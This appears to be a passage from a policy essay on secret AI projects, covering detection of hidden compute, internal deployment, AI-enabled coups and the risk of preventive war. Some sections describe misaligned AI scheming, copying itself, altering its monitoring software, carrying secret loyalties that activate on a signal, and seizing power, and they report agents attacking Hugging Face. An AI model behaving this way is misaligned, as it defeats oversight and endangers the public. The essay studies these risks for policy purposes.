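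AI researchers are fairly easy to keep track of for now. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the field. An intelligence service could notice if 50 of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, much as Flyorov did with the physicists. But silence is weaker evidence today because companies also keep research to themselves for commercial reasons. Agencies can also intercept communications and search financial records for hiring and chip rentals. Intercepts may come too late, however. American codebreakers did not identify Fuchs from Soviet cables until 1949, the year of the first Soviet bomb test.

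Algorithmic research is the hardest part of an AI project to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the field eventually needs a larger cluster, which is easier to detect.

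This could change as AI takes over more of the research. A state might then need only a few dozen trusted people to supervise a large automated workforce, leaving fewer people who could expose the project by defecting, travelling with their families or complaining to former colleagues. Scher notes that copies of an AI system are much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they run on consumer hardware.

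### How large a secret, and for how long?

The most detailed attempt to quantify a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes the United States and China agreeing to slow AI down and account for their chips. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, so its hidden project has to go undetected while both governments are already looking for one.

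The team's covert-project supplement assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that China's diversion and US enforcement are equally competent. Under these assumptions, it estimates with 80 percent confidence that China acquires between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 in the scenario, so China's covert share would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, which would be a third of one percent of the 2029 stock.

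In the scenario that Hamamoto (2026) summarises in *What Is AI 2040?*, investigators cannot trace about 1 percent of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners retired old chips. Analysts later use satellite images to find data centres that hold half of these missing chips. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, puts the traceable share at 98.5 percent on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. That leaves 1.5 percent hidden, which is close to the pessimistic end of the scenario team's range.

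In the scenario branch with a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100e, only a third of the team's own median of 1.5 million. However, that median does not account for the chance that someone later finds the project.

About half of the declared 200 million H100e are used for AI research, so the hidden project has roughly one two-hundredth of the computing power that declared projects use for it. The authors think computing power is a key driver of progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that a project this far behind would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

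A different, crude calculation shows how much their answer depends on the pace of algorithmic improvement. Suppose the hidden project never gets another chip and has to match the research computing that the declared projects do in 2029 alone. If its software never improves, this takes 200 years. If its software becomes twice as efficient every year, the yearly totals grow as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their sum passes 200 in the eighth year. If efficiency doubles every two years, it takes until the fourteenth year. If it doubles every six months, roughly today's pace according to the estimate Sytsma uses, it takes less than five years. So a decade is a reasonable figure only if algorithms improve much more slowly than they do now.

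The paper acknowledges this, and slowing algorithmic progress is a central part of its plan. Under the plan, most progress would come from bigger declared data centres, because a hidden project can easily copy an idea but not a data centre. However, the paper's scenario also makes nearly all AI research public, and the paper concedes that any covert project would immediately learn of a new paradigm.

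How much a small project could gain from published research depends on what kind of ideas remain to be found. A participant in the AI Futures Project's public discussion defended the plan by arguing that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress helps only at large scale, so a small project would gain little from reading about it. Another participant expected someone to discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted the governments to restrict publication and post researchers in each other's laboratories. But both governments would then know the method, and either could secretly use it. Under either plan, counting chips offers little protection once a dangerous system can run on a small number of them.

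The computing power needed to train a given system also falls without any dramatic discovery. Astral Codex Ten warns that systems which need a city-sized data centre today may later need only a university's equipment, and that agreements between countries that don't trust each other would then become impossible. If the requirement halved eight times, that would more than make up for a two-hundredfold shortage of chips. The declared projects would benefit from the same halvings, so the hidden project would still be behind them, but its system could still be dangerous, for instance if it could design a pathogen.

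The timing of the agreement may matter most. In the scenario, it begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. The team considers covert projects much more worrying if controls begin later, when AI is already doing most of the research. A hidden project would then start with a capable automated workforce. A state would presumably also have more chips if it had been setting them aside for three years instead of one. Team members had different intuitions about this while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

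Some critics think the team worries too much. Most chips under heavy use may fail within about five years, so a project that has to last a decade would need a secret supply of new ones. A hidden AI system would also have to gain power in the outside world, and if it did this by building robots and drone armies, satellites would show the factories. This last argument is weaker in the world of *AI 2040*, where the hidden system could try to seize the many existing robots and declared data centres instead of building its own.

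### What an alarm is worth

An intelligence service that watches for covert projects will sometimes miss one and sometimes raise a false alarm. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power, without relying on any agreement. Suppose they build a system that raises an alarm 80 percent of the time when a rival has a covert project and 10 percent of the time when it does not. Suppose also that, before seeing any evidence, they put the chance of a covert project at 10 percent.

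In 1,000 situations like this one, the rival would have a project in 100, and the system would raise 80 alarms. In the other 900 it would raise 90 false alarms. Only 80 of the 170 alarms would be true, so the chance of a project after an alarm is 47 percent. A minister who heard only that the system catches four projects out of five would probably guess a much higher number. The absence of an alarm leaves less doubt, because it lowers the chance of a project from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent.

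The result depends heavily on the assumed probability that a covert project exists, which is the least certain number in the calculation. If that probability is 1 percent, only 7.5 percent of alarms are true. The share is even lower if the agency applies the same test to individual buildings. If one of 1,000 large industrial sites is a hidden data centre, the test would produce about 100 false alarms and might still miss the data centre.

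If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance that there is a real project rises from 47 to 88 percent. But independent sources are hard to find. An ordinary supercomputer mistaken for a secret AI project will look suspicious in both infrared images and electricity records, so those two sources tend to be wrong together. Shipping records or a scientist's testimony would be wrong for different reasons, so either would add more evidence.

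Witnesses can also mislead. Pasechnik told the truth about Soviet biological weapons, but an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented the mobile weapons laboratories that the United States cited in 2003 as grounds for invading Iraq. Scher's list includes interviews with researchers and short-notice inspections, which could help establish whether an alarm is real. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand such an inspection at any site in any member state, but none has ever done so.

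## Could a company hide how capable its AI is?

To hide its best model, a company only has to keep it off the market. It does not need a secret site, because the same servers, in a data centre that everyone knows about, can run last year's model for customers or a far better one for the company's own engineers.

Companies often use their leading models internally before releasing them, sometimes for a long time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects the public evidence of this in a report for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. If software efficiency doubled every month, a six-month delay would hide a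 64-fold gain.

### The loop inside the company

Stix and colleagues expect the AI systems a company uses internally to have weaker safeguards and wider powers than those it sells. Engineers already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. An internal system might also read and change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is conjecture because companies publish so little about internal use.

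AI research is probably the most valuable job a company could give its AI internally, because it could set off an intelligence explosion. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a company's algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, but with the AI's help they become nine times as efficient. This doubles the rate of progress, so the company makes a year's normal progress in six months. Stix and colleagues call it a tripling, but that would require a 27-fold gain each year. The example also holds the speed-up constant, though in reality it could grow or fade.

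Stix and colleagues argue that this kind of progress might produce no visible warning, because it comes from better software and the company would not have to build or buy anything unusual. The argument is most convincing for an acceleration that lasts a few months, since a longer one would probably need more chips for experiments. Outsiders might also notice that a company owns far more computing power than its customers could be using. To work that out, they would need to know how many people use each model and how much computing each answer takes, and the company could still say that the rest goes to training.

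The paper warns that power could build up unnoticed in two ways. A misaligned system might scheme, meaning it pursues its own goals while pretending to be aligned. If it had wide permissions, it could make hidden copies of itself, alter the monitoring software and shape its successors, and the company's managers would know no more about it than anyone else. Or the system might do exactly what the managers want. A company with millions of tireless AI workers could outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry it entered, faster than regulators could investigate.

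### Would a company want to keep it secret?

A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have several reasons to say nothing. It might gain more by using its best model to improve the next one than by selling access to it. Competitors could learn from a released model, or redouble their efforts once they saw it. Foreign spies would also learn from a public announcement what to steal. The company might also fear its own government, which could take it over or order it to slow down.

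Money is the main reason to expect AI companies to reveal what their models can do. The companies pay for chips with revenue and investors' capital, and a popular product attracts both, as well as staff. A company that withheld its best model while two competitors sold equally good ones would lose customers and gain little. But it could still bring in money by selling an older model, or by giving limited access to a few trading firms that would pay a great deal for slightly better analysis. Investors might also accept a private demonstration instead of a public release.

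Leaks are a serious obstacle as long as people do the research. If each person who knows has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the acceleration in any month, a secret shared by 500 employees has a 95 percent chance of leaking within six months. With 20 employees and an AI workforce, the chance falls to 11 percent. The company can read everything its AI workers write, erase their memories and keep them off the internet, which it could hardly do to its engineers. It could also use AI to watch the remaining staff for signs that they were about to talk.

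Even a whistleblower might not convince anyone. People in the industry often announce astonishing breakthroughs, so a post claiming that the intelligence explosion had begun would not stand out. Internal messages or logs of the system at work would be better evidence, but an employee who copied them could be prosecuted. A ruthless company could even circulate false leaks beforehand to teach the public to ignore true ones.

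Governments could make concealment easier or harder. Officials might insist on tighter secrecy to keep the system from a foreign rival, in which case some ministers would know about it but the public and legislature would not. They might also demand regular access, which would make it hard for the company to deceive them. A company would probably struggle to conceal for years that it had a much better system. Hiding how much better it was for a few months seems feasible, and that might be long enough to gain a decisive lead if progress were very fast.

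### The withheld models of 2026

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February after a 24-hour alignment review, the first Anthropic had arranged before using a model widely inside the company. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but decided against general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Instead, Anthropic gave selected partners access for defensive work. The model may have stayed secret for only a month, since *Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Build Fast with AI, dates an accidental leak to 26 March.

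After April the lead was hardly secret. Anthropic published extensive test results and let outside groups, including government organisations, examine the model. But the public had to rely on the company's judgement on the question that matters most here, whether AI was already accelerating its own development. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, but said it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

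In June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. Ordinary customers could therefore test much of the model's ability, but not the high-risk abilities that would most interest a rival's defence ministry. Some of the fuller evidence was also withheld from the public, as the system card Anthropic published in September refers readers to a redacted version of its August risk report.

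In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Mathematicians can check the proofs without access to the model, but they cannot learn from the proofs how much computing the model used, how often it failed or whether it is equally good at designing AI.

Companies may also learn late what their own systems have done. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack had ended a week earlier. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. These delays do not prove concealment. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI worked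 out who was responsible, and a rule requiring companies to report what they know would not have led to an earlier report.

### From a hidden system to a seizure of power

An AI lead too small to defeat a foreign state might still be enough for the actor who holds it to take over their own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for Forethought. People who seize power have always needed other people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners had tanks in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

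AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems replaced soldiers, police officers and civil servants, a leader could give illegal orders to systems that had no conscience and no relatives among the protesters. A head of state could set this up openly by insisting that military AI obey no one else. The leader's intention would be secret, even if everyone knew how capable the system was.

A company's managers would need to be more deceptive, and could use what Davidson and his co-authors call secret loyalties, which are a model's hidden tendencies to serve particular people. A chief executive might train such a loyalty into a model and sell the model to the defence ministry. The model would pass the ministry's tests and run supply systems or drones properly for years, then obey the executive on a given signal. If it also helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

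The third danger they describe, exclusive access, depends most directly on a hidden lead. If only an executive and five researchers could use a system that plans and hacks better than any government agency, they could use it to find compromising material on officials, win contracts that put their software inside the armed forces, and choose when to make each move. Stix and colleagues describe a similar group that starts with legitimate work and gradually turns to pursuing its own ends. Ordinary corporate crimes need accountants, lawyers and assistants, any of whom may object or keep a copy of an email, but the AI could do those jobs instead.

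*AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and secret loyalties, singles out executives as a special risk because a sudden jump in capability may expose them to unusual temptation or pressure. It also notes that, as far as its authors know, no court has tested whether the main US computer-crime law applies to employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

There are good reasons to doubt that a coup would be this easy. A company with a secretly superior system would not control the armed forces unless they first handed over a great deal of work to AI, which would take years and give other people time to object. The armed forces could also buy from several suppliers so that no one company's model controlled everything. Secret loyalties would also be difficult to build. *AI Integrity* places sophisticated ones among the hardest attacks it considers, far harder than making a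 model perform worse. The loyalty would have to survive further training and go unnoticed by auditors, who might have powerful AI of their own.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI. If it were misaligned, they might remove everyone who could resist and then find that it would not obey them. This risk should deter a careful executive, but it should not reassure everyone else much, because the AI could seize power instead. The objections are strongest while companies have similar AI capabilities and governments still rely on human staff. They weaken if one company gets far ahead unnoticed after the government has automated its work.

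### What outsiders are entitled to know

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares both laws with the European Union's rules and examines how far they cover systems used only inside the company.

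In both states a company must publish a transparency report before it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use does not require one. Large developers must still explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, though neither law defines "extensively".

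Large developers must also send regulators summaries of their assessments of internal risk. In California, these are due every three months or at another reasonable interval, according to an analysis by the state legislature. If software efficiency doubled every month, a model's successor could be eight times as efficient by the time the next summary was due. California's summaries go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, and the text of the law published by Plural Policy exempts them from public-records requests. Regulators don't get the underlying test data or an independent way to check the company's account.

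New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California allows 15 days, though both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A secret acceleration that harmed nobody might not count as an incident. Kwon and Casper found that New York's law lacks California's protections for certain employees who report dangers. New York makes large developers register, so officials know whom to ask, but the register does not list their internal models. Kwon and Casper's comparison does not include Illinois's bill, SB 315.

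The position in Europe is less certain. The EU's AI Act applies when a provider puts a system into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. Kwon and Casper think the exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover a company that uses AI to develop commercial models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) presents several arguments for including internal models but leaves the question open. Even if the Act applies, companies don't have to give regulators a detailed report on a model's capabilities until they place it on the market. Before then, officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

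Regulators can often demand more information, but they first need to know there is something to ask about. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Embedded evaluators would bring AI companies closer to that model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and ANI (2026) reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

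On-site evaluators could notice a gradual acceleration that a quarterly summary would miss, if they could see all the training runs and test the newest internal models. They would also need permission to report what they found to someone outside the company. The pledges are voluntary and do not bind any other developer. A company could withdraw its pledge just when inspection mattered most, although a sudden withdrawal would itself be a warning. Evaluators who watched every official project could still miss a small group running its own work under another team's name.

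## Why would a hidden or suspected lead raise the risk of war?

If two governments both knew how a war between them would end, they could save many lives by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of why they sometimes fight anyway. It traces wars between rational states to two problems, and a secret lead in AI would make both worse.

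### Why bargains fail

Suppose states A and B both want a province that each values at 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the war does damage worth c to each side. On average, A gets p − c from fighting and B gets 1 − p − c. Any peaceful split that gives A between p − c and p + c is better for both than war. If A would win 60 percent of the time and war does damage worth 0.1 to each side, both should accept any division that gives A between 50 and 70 percent. Such a range exists however strong A is, so a large advantage gives the weaker state a worse deal but does not in itself lead to war.

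One reason states fail to reach a settlement they both prefer to war is that they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose A has a secret AI system that raises its chance of winning to 90 percent. A now wants at least 0.8 of what is in dispute, but B still believes the old figure and will concede no more than 0.7. A can say it is stronger than it looks, but it would say the same if it were bluffing, so B has no reason to believe it. They may fight even though both would have accepted a split giving A 0.85 if B had known the truth.

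The other reason is the commitment problem, which is the inability of a rising power to promise credibly that it will not exploit its future strength. Suppose everyone knows that A would win with probability p today and with a higher probability, p′, next year. If B fights now, it can expect 1 − p − c. If it waits, A can push it down next year to what it would get by fighting then, which is 1 − p′ − c. A might try to buy peace today with a concession it can't take back later, worth g to B. B prefers to fight now if

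1 − p − c > g + 1 − p′ − c, which simplifies to p′ − p > g.

The losses from war cancel out because they weaken B's position equally in both years. If A's chance of winning is about to jump from 50 to 90 percent, A has to give B something worth at least 0.4 immediately. A would willingly promise to be generous next year, but nobody could enforce that promise. If the same rise took eight years, at five points a year, A could probably keep the peace with a much smaller concession each year.

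Information and commitment problems can occur together. Powell (2006) treats commitment problems either as an addition to information problems or as the main cause of a war. With a secret AI project, B does not know how strong A will become, and could not rely on A's promises even if it did. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both problems, especially commitment, create a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence.

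### Attacking on a suspicion

So far B has known that the shift is coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study what happens when it does not. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power result from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails in their model. The state does not invest because it expects a preventive attack, which a rival would launch now because it expects the state to be stronger later. If rivals can't see the investment, the state may be tempted to finish the work in secret and then reveal it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

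A simple calculation shows how much evidence B would want. Let q be B's belief that A has a decisive project, s the chance that a strike stops it, L what B loses if the project succeeds, and c the cost of striking. If B does nothing, it expects to lose qL. If it strikes, it pays c and still expects to lose q(1 − s)L, because the strike may fail. Striking is therefore better when

q × s × L > c.

With s = 0.5, L = 0.8 and c = 0.2, B should strike once q passes 0.5. The table shows how this threshold changes with the other numbers, all of which are invented.

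| Situation | s | L | c | B strikes if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic example | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| A strike that is certain to work | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Cheap, deniable sabotage | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 31% |
| A likely and terrible retaliation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | never |
| A useful but modest AI project | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | never |

B could attack while far from sure that the project exists, if it fears the project enough and thinks it can stop it with little loss to itself. In the earlier example of an imperfect warning system, one alarm raised the probability of a covert project to 47 percent, and a second, independent alarm raised it to 88 percent. B would hold back after the first alarm and attack after the second, and in about one in eight such attacks there would be no project.

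Waiting for better evidence may not help. Suppose B puts q at 60 percent today and expects to know for certain in six months. A strike now would save B 0.24 on average, slightly more than B would lose by striking. But if A spends those six months spreading the project over more sites, a strike might then have only a 20 percent chance of working. Even if B were certain by then, a strike would save it just 0.16, less than it would lose by striking, so B has to act on weak evidence or give up the option.

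Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. In a simplified version of their game, if A almost never armed, B would never attack, which would tempt A to arm. But if A nearly always armed, B would always attack, and A would waste its money on arming. A therefore arms just often enough to leave B undecided about attacking. In the basic example that is half the time, so half of B's attacks hit an A that is not arming. If B's strikes were certain to work, A would arm only a quarter of the time, but B would be willing to attack on that 25 percent chance, so three-quarters of its attacks would hit an A that is not arming.

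Openness may not keep the peace in AI as it does in their model. For openness to work, the threat of attack has to be believable, and a nuclear-armed state might openly build a decisive system because it expects nobody to dare bomb it. The investment would also have to look like a military decision. Monteiro's earlier summary of the work, *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, contrasts such decisions with shifts that come from economic growth, which he says are seldom large and rapid. AI has some of both, because companies buy the chips to make money and a government could turn them to military research later.

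### What a suspected state can show

If A hides its project perfectly, q stays low and B does not attack. A preventive attack is most likely when B suspects that A has a project, whether or not it does. A perfectly hidden lead could still cause a war, as in the province example, because B might refuse terms it would have accepted if it had known how weak its position was.

An innocent state has the difficult task of proving that it has no secret project. Suppose B is 60 percent sure that A has one, and A invites inspectors who would find a real project 30 percent of the time. If they find nothing, B's belief falls only to 51 percent, still above the threshold in the basic example. Inspectors who would find a real project 90 percent of the time could bring it down to 13 percent, but they would need access to nearly every place that could house one, including military sites that A has legitimate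 reasons to keep closed.

A state that really is ahead might want to deter B by revealing its strength. A hidden capability can't deter anyone, but an enemy who learns of it can look for a way to counter it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, 2020) argues that the choice depends largely on how easily the enemy could counter the capability and on whether the state has similar ones to fall back on. A state with a hundred ways into an enemy's command network might demonstrate one, but a state with only one will probably keep it secret, because the enemy could close it within a week.

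Many of the advantages AI might provide are fragile. A leader whose system had found a flaw in its rival's air defences could use it in a war, but mentioning it in a negotiation would let the rival fix it. Research ability is easier to show safely. Publishing difficult proofs, as OpenAI did with its mathematical manuscripts, shows that a strong system exists without revealing how it works. But a demonstration that impresses B also raises q, which is dangerous if the system is not yet strong enough to protect A.

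A sensible A would therefore say nothing until its system works. At the beginning, it has little to reveal. Halfway through, it has a project that B would like to destroy and no new means of preventing that. Once the system works, A could announce it and perhaps deter any attack. A sensible B would know this, so A's silence would do little to reassure it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that cites Green and Long, says it is difficult to determine when revealing clandestine capabilities is stabilising and when it should be avoided.

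### Three suspected bomb programmes

No state has yet attacked another to stop an AI project, but governments have considered or launched preventive attacks on suspected nuclear weapons programmes. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the American debate about China from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help prevent one. Khrushchev showed no interest. By August 1964 American analysts had identified the test site at Lop Nur in satellite photographs. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one on 16 October.

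In this case q was practically 1. The State Department's policy planners argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, and that an attack would probably only delay the arsenal. In the formula's terms, they thought L and s were too low to justify c. They were probably right to be cautious about s. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack planned around plutonium production might have missed the most important facilities.

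Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Israel's government thought that an Iraqi bomb would threaten the country's existence, so L was about as high as it can be. The reactor was a single, visible building, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret programme. Foreign governments learned how large that programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991. A state that bombed its rival's best-known data centre might likewise end up facing a smaller but better hidden project.

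The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed it still had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. In *War and Chance*, Friedman counts this among the cases in which experts overestimated a probability. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 without finding the weapons, and American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years earlier. Saddam Hussein had made his denials hard to believe. He needed to reassure the United States, but he later told an American interrogator that he had been reluctant to look defenceless to Iran. A company or country with a mediocre AI programme could have the same difficulty reassuring its rivals if it wanted investors or a hostile neighbour to think the programme was brilliant.

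Debs and Monteiro discuss the invasion of Iraq alongside their model in a blog post on the war's causes. The invasion fits their claim that states may attack without conclusive evidence, but this does not prove that the model explains the war. David Lake, who wrote a reply, had earlier argued that biased judgement and domestic politics also mattered, and no estimate of s or L captures those. American officials also badly underestimated c, which a rational calculation would have included. Erik Gartzke objects more generally in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the conditions supposed to cause wars also exist between states that do not fight, so no one can use them to predict which dispute will turn violent.

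The biggest difference between these cases and a contest between the United States and China over AI is that none of the three targets had nuclear weapons at the time. Because both countries have them, an attack should be much less likely.

### The argument applied to AI

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand what it could do. They argue that the United States could race for it without a significant risk of great-power war only if one of three conditions held. The first is that its rivals haven't noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be nobody to race against. The second is that the United States deceives its rivals about its progress, which Katzke and Futerman consider unlikely. The third is that the rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning, which would require a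 dangerously close race.

They also describe a dilemma about spies. If China can steal the results of an American project, the lead will not last, but if American security is good enough to prevent theft, China loses its cheapest way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. Very tight security would probably also concentrate the project at a few guarded sites, where a single attack would do more damage. In the formula, better protection against spies could raise s.

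A rival need not start a full-scale war. Katzke and Futerman think it might try cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or possibly even small nuclear weapons, hoping the fighting would stay limited. It might not, since the Americans would have to decide within hours whether the explosions were the whole attack or the beginning of a larger one. But a government that expected to lose its independence anyway might take the chance. The argument holds only if leaders are as well informed as Katzke and Futerman assume.

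How quickly the advantage arrives may matter more than who is ahead. Pruet and colleagues, who interviewed senior American national security experts, imagine two countries. The leader can race or agree to preserve rough parity, and the country behind can attack or wait. If AI improves gradually as resources increase, the weaker country would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If capability jumps and quickly becomes decisive, the weaker country has a much stronger incentive to attack first. This follows from the condition p′ − p > g, since small shifts leave time for small concessions. A country that believes it has time to respond is also less likely to escalate, so its estimate of the speed matters as much as the actual speed.

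Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary in the rest. In planning, for example, a smooth improvement could have abrupt effects. A commander might set a trap by offering an easy advance that ruins the enemy's supply lines ten decisions later. The enemy would have to see ten decisions ahead reliably to avoid it, so improving from nine to ten could matter enormously, and neither side might know beforehand where that threshold was. They add that advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside. Rivals are most likely to act on suspicion when an advantage could be both abrupt and impossible to see coming.

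In her collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest time is a long, murky period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Transparency would certainly help, but speed is harder to defend because it would turn a series of small shifts in power into one large one. In a fast race without transparency, states would face that large shift and could still easily misjudge one another.

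In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. He also notes that a country that already had AGI might attack a competitor to protect its monopoly, so the danger comes from the leading side as well as the one behind. Both sides would have trouble reducing this danger. Hiding and hardening a project makes an attack less likely to work but also makes the project look more threatening, while opening it up reassures the rival but reveals what to target. Sabotage and small cyberattacks are particularly hard to deter because the attacker may expect never to be identified. The attacker therefore risks less, and in the table this lower-risk option becomes attractive at a lower level of suspicion than open war, even though it usually fails. Some writers want to base a system of deterrence on such sabotage.

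*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is the most recent of these works and takes the reasons for doubt most seriously. It first explains why AI would make the balance of power harder to judge. Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but they can't count AI that way, and tests of what it can do are often wrong. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. In a crisis, officials would face huge amounts of machine-generated information, some of it possibly planted by a third country. Each government could come to believe that it would probably win, which is Fearon's problem of private information on a larger scale.

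Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why leaders might not attack. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over ostensibly harmless activity in the other's data centres.

These are good reasons, but some will last longer than others. The disbelief could disappear quickly, and a president who says that whoever wins AI wins presumably already takes the idea seriously. The nuclear objection is more durable. If c is high enough, no suspicion justifies an attack, as the fourth row of the table shows. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to keep a rival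 from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. On that view, a secret that leaked late could be more dangerous than one that leaked early, because the evidence would be stronger and there would be less time to negotiate.

Uncertainty can also restrain governments. The abstract of *Peaceful Uncertainty* describes a model in which states must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than in models where states know those shifts in advance. States that keep revising their estimates have less reason to treat any one forecast as an emergency. This is reassuring about ordinary military growth, but less so about a technology that might improve faster in one year than in the previous ten, because past capabilities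 would then be a poor guide. Fearon adds that if both sides suspect their command systems have been hacked, they may trust their own war plans less and become slightly more reluctant to start a conflict.

He also thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and worries more about two frightened governments in an intense crisis. AI could cause that fear during a crisis that began over something else. Taiwan is the obvious candidate, since China claims the island and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a confrontation there more likely to end in war. A Chinese government that suspected a secret American lead might see a blockade as its last chance to close the gap, and Washington would have to judge whether China was after the island or its chip factories.

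## Does secrecy make competitors more careful or more reckless?

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI can attack, or it can hurry its own work, for instance by testing its systems less or using them before anyone knows whether they are aligned. Secrecy could make hurrying more or less likely. A team that can't see its competitors' progress may imagine that they are about to win, but it would have a definite reason to cut corners if it could see a competitor one step behind.

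In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this problem and concluded that the danger grows as teams know more about one another's capabilities and their own. Later models keep most of this set-up but often reach the opposite conclusion.

### The original model

Each team has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's system matters. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

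A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do.

With two teams, the three information conditions work as follows.

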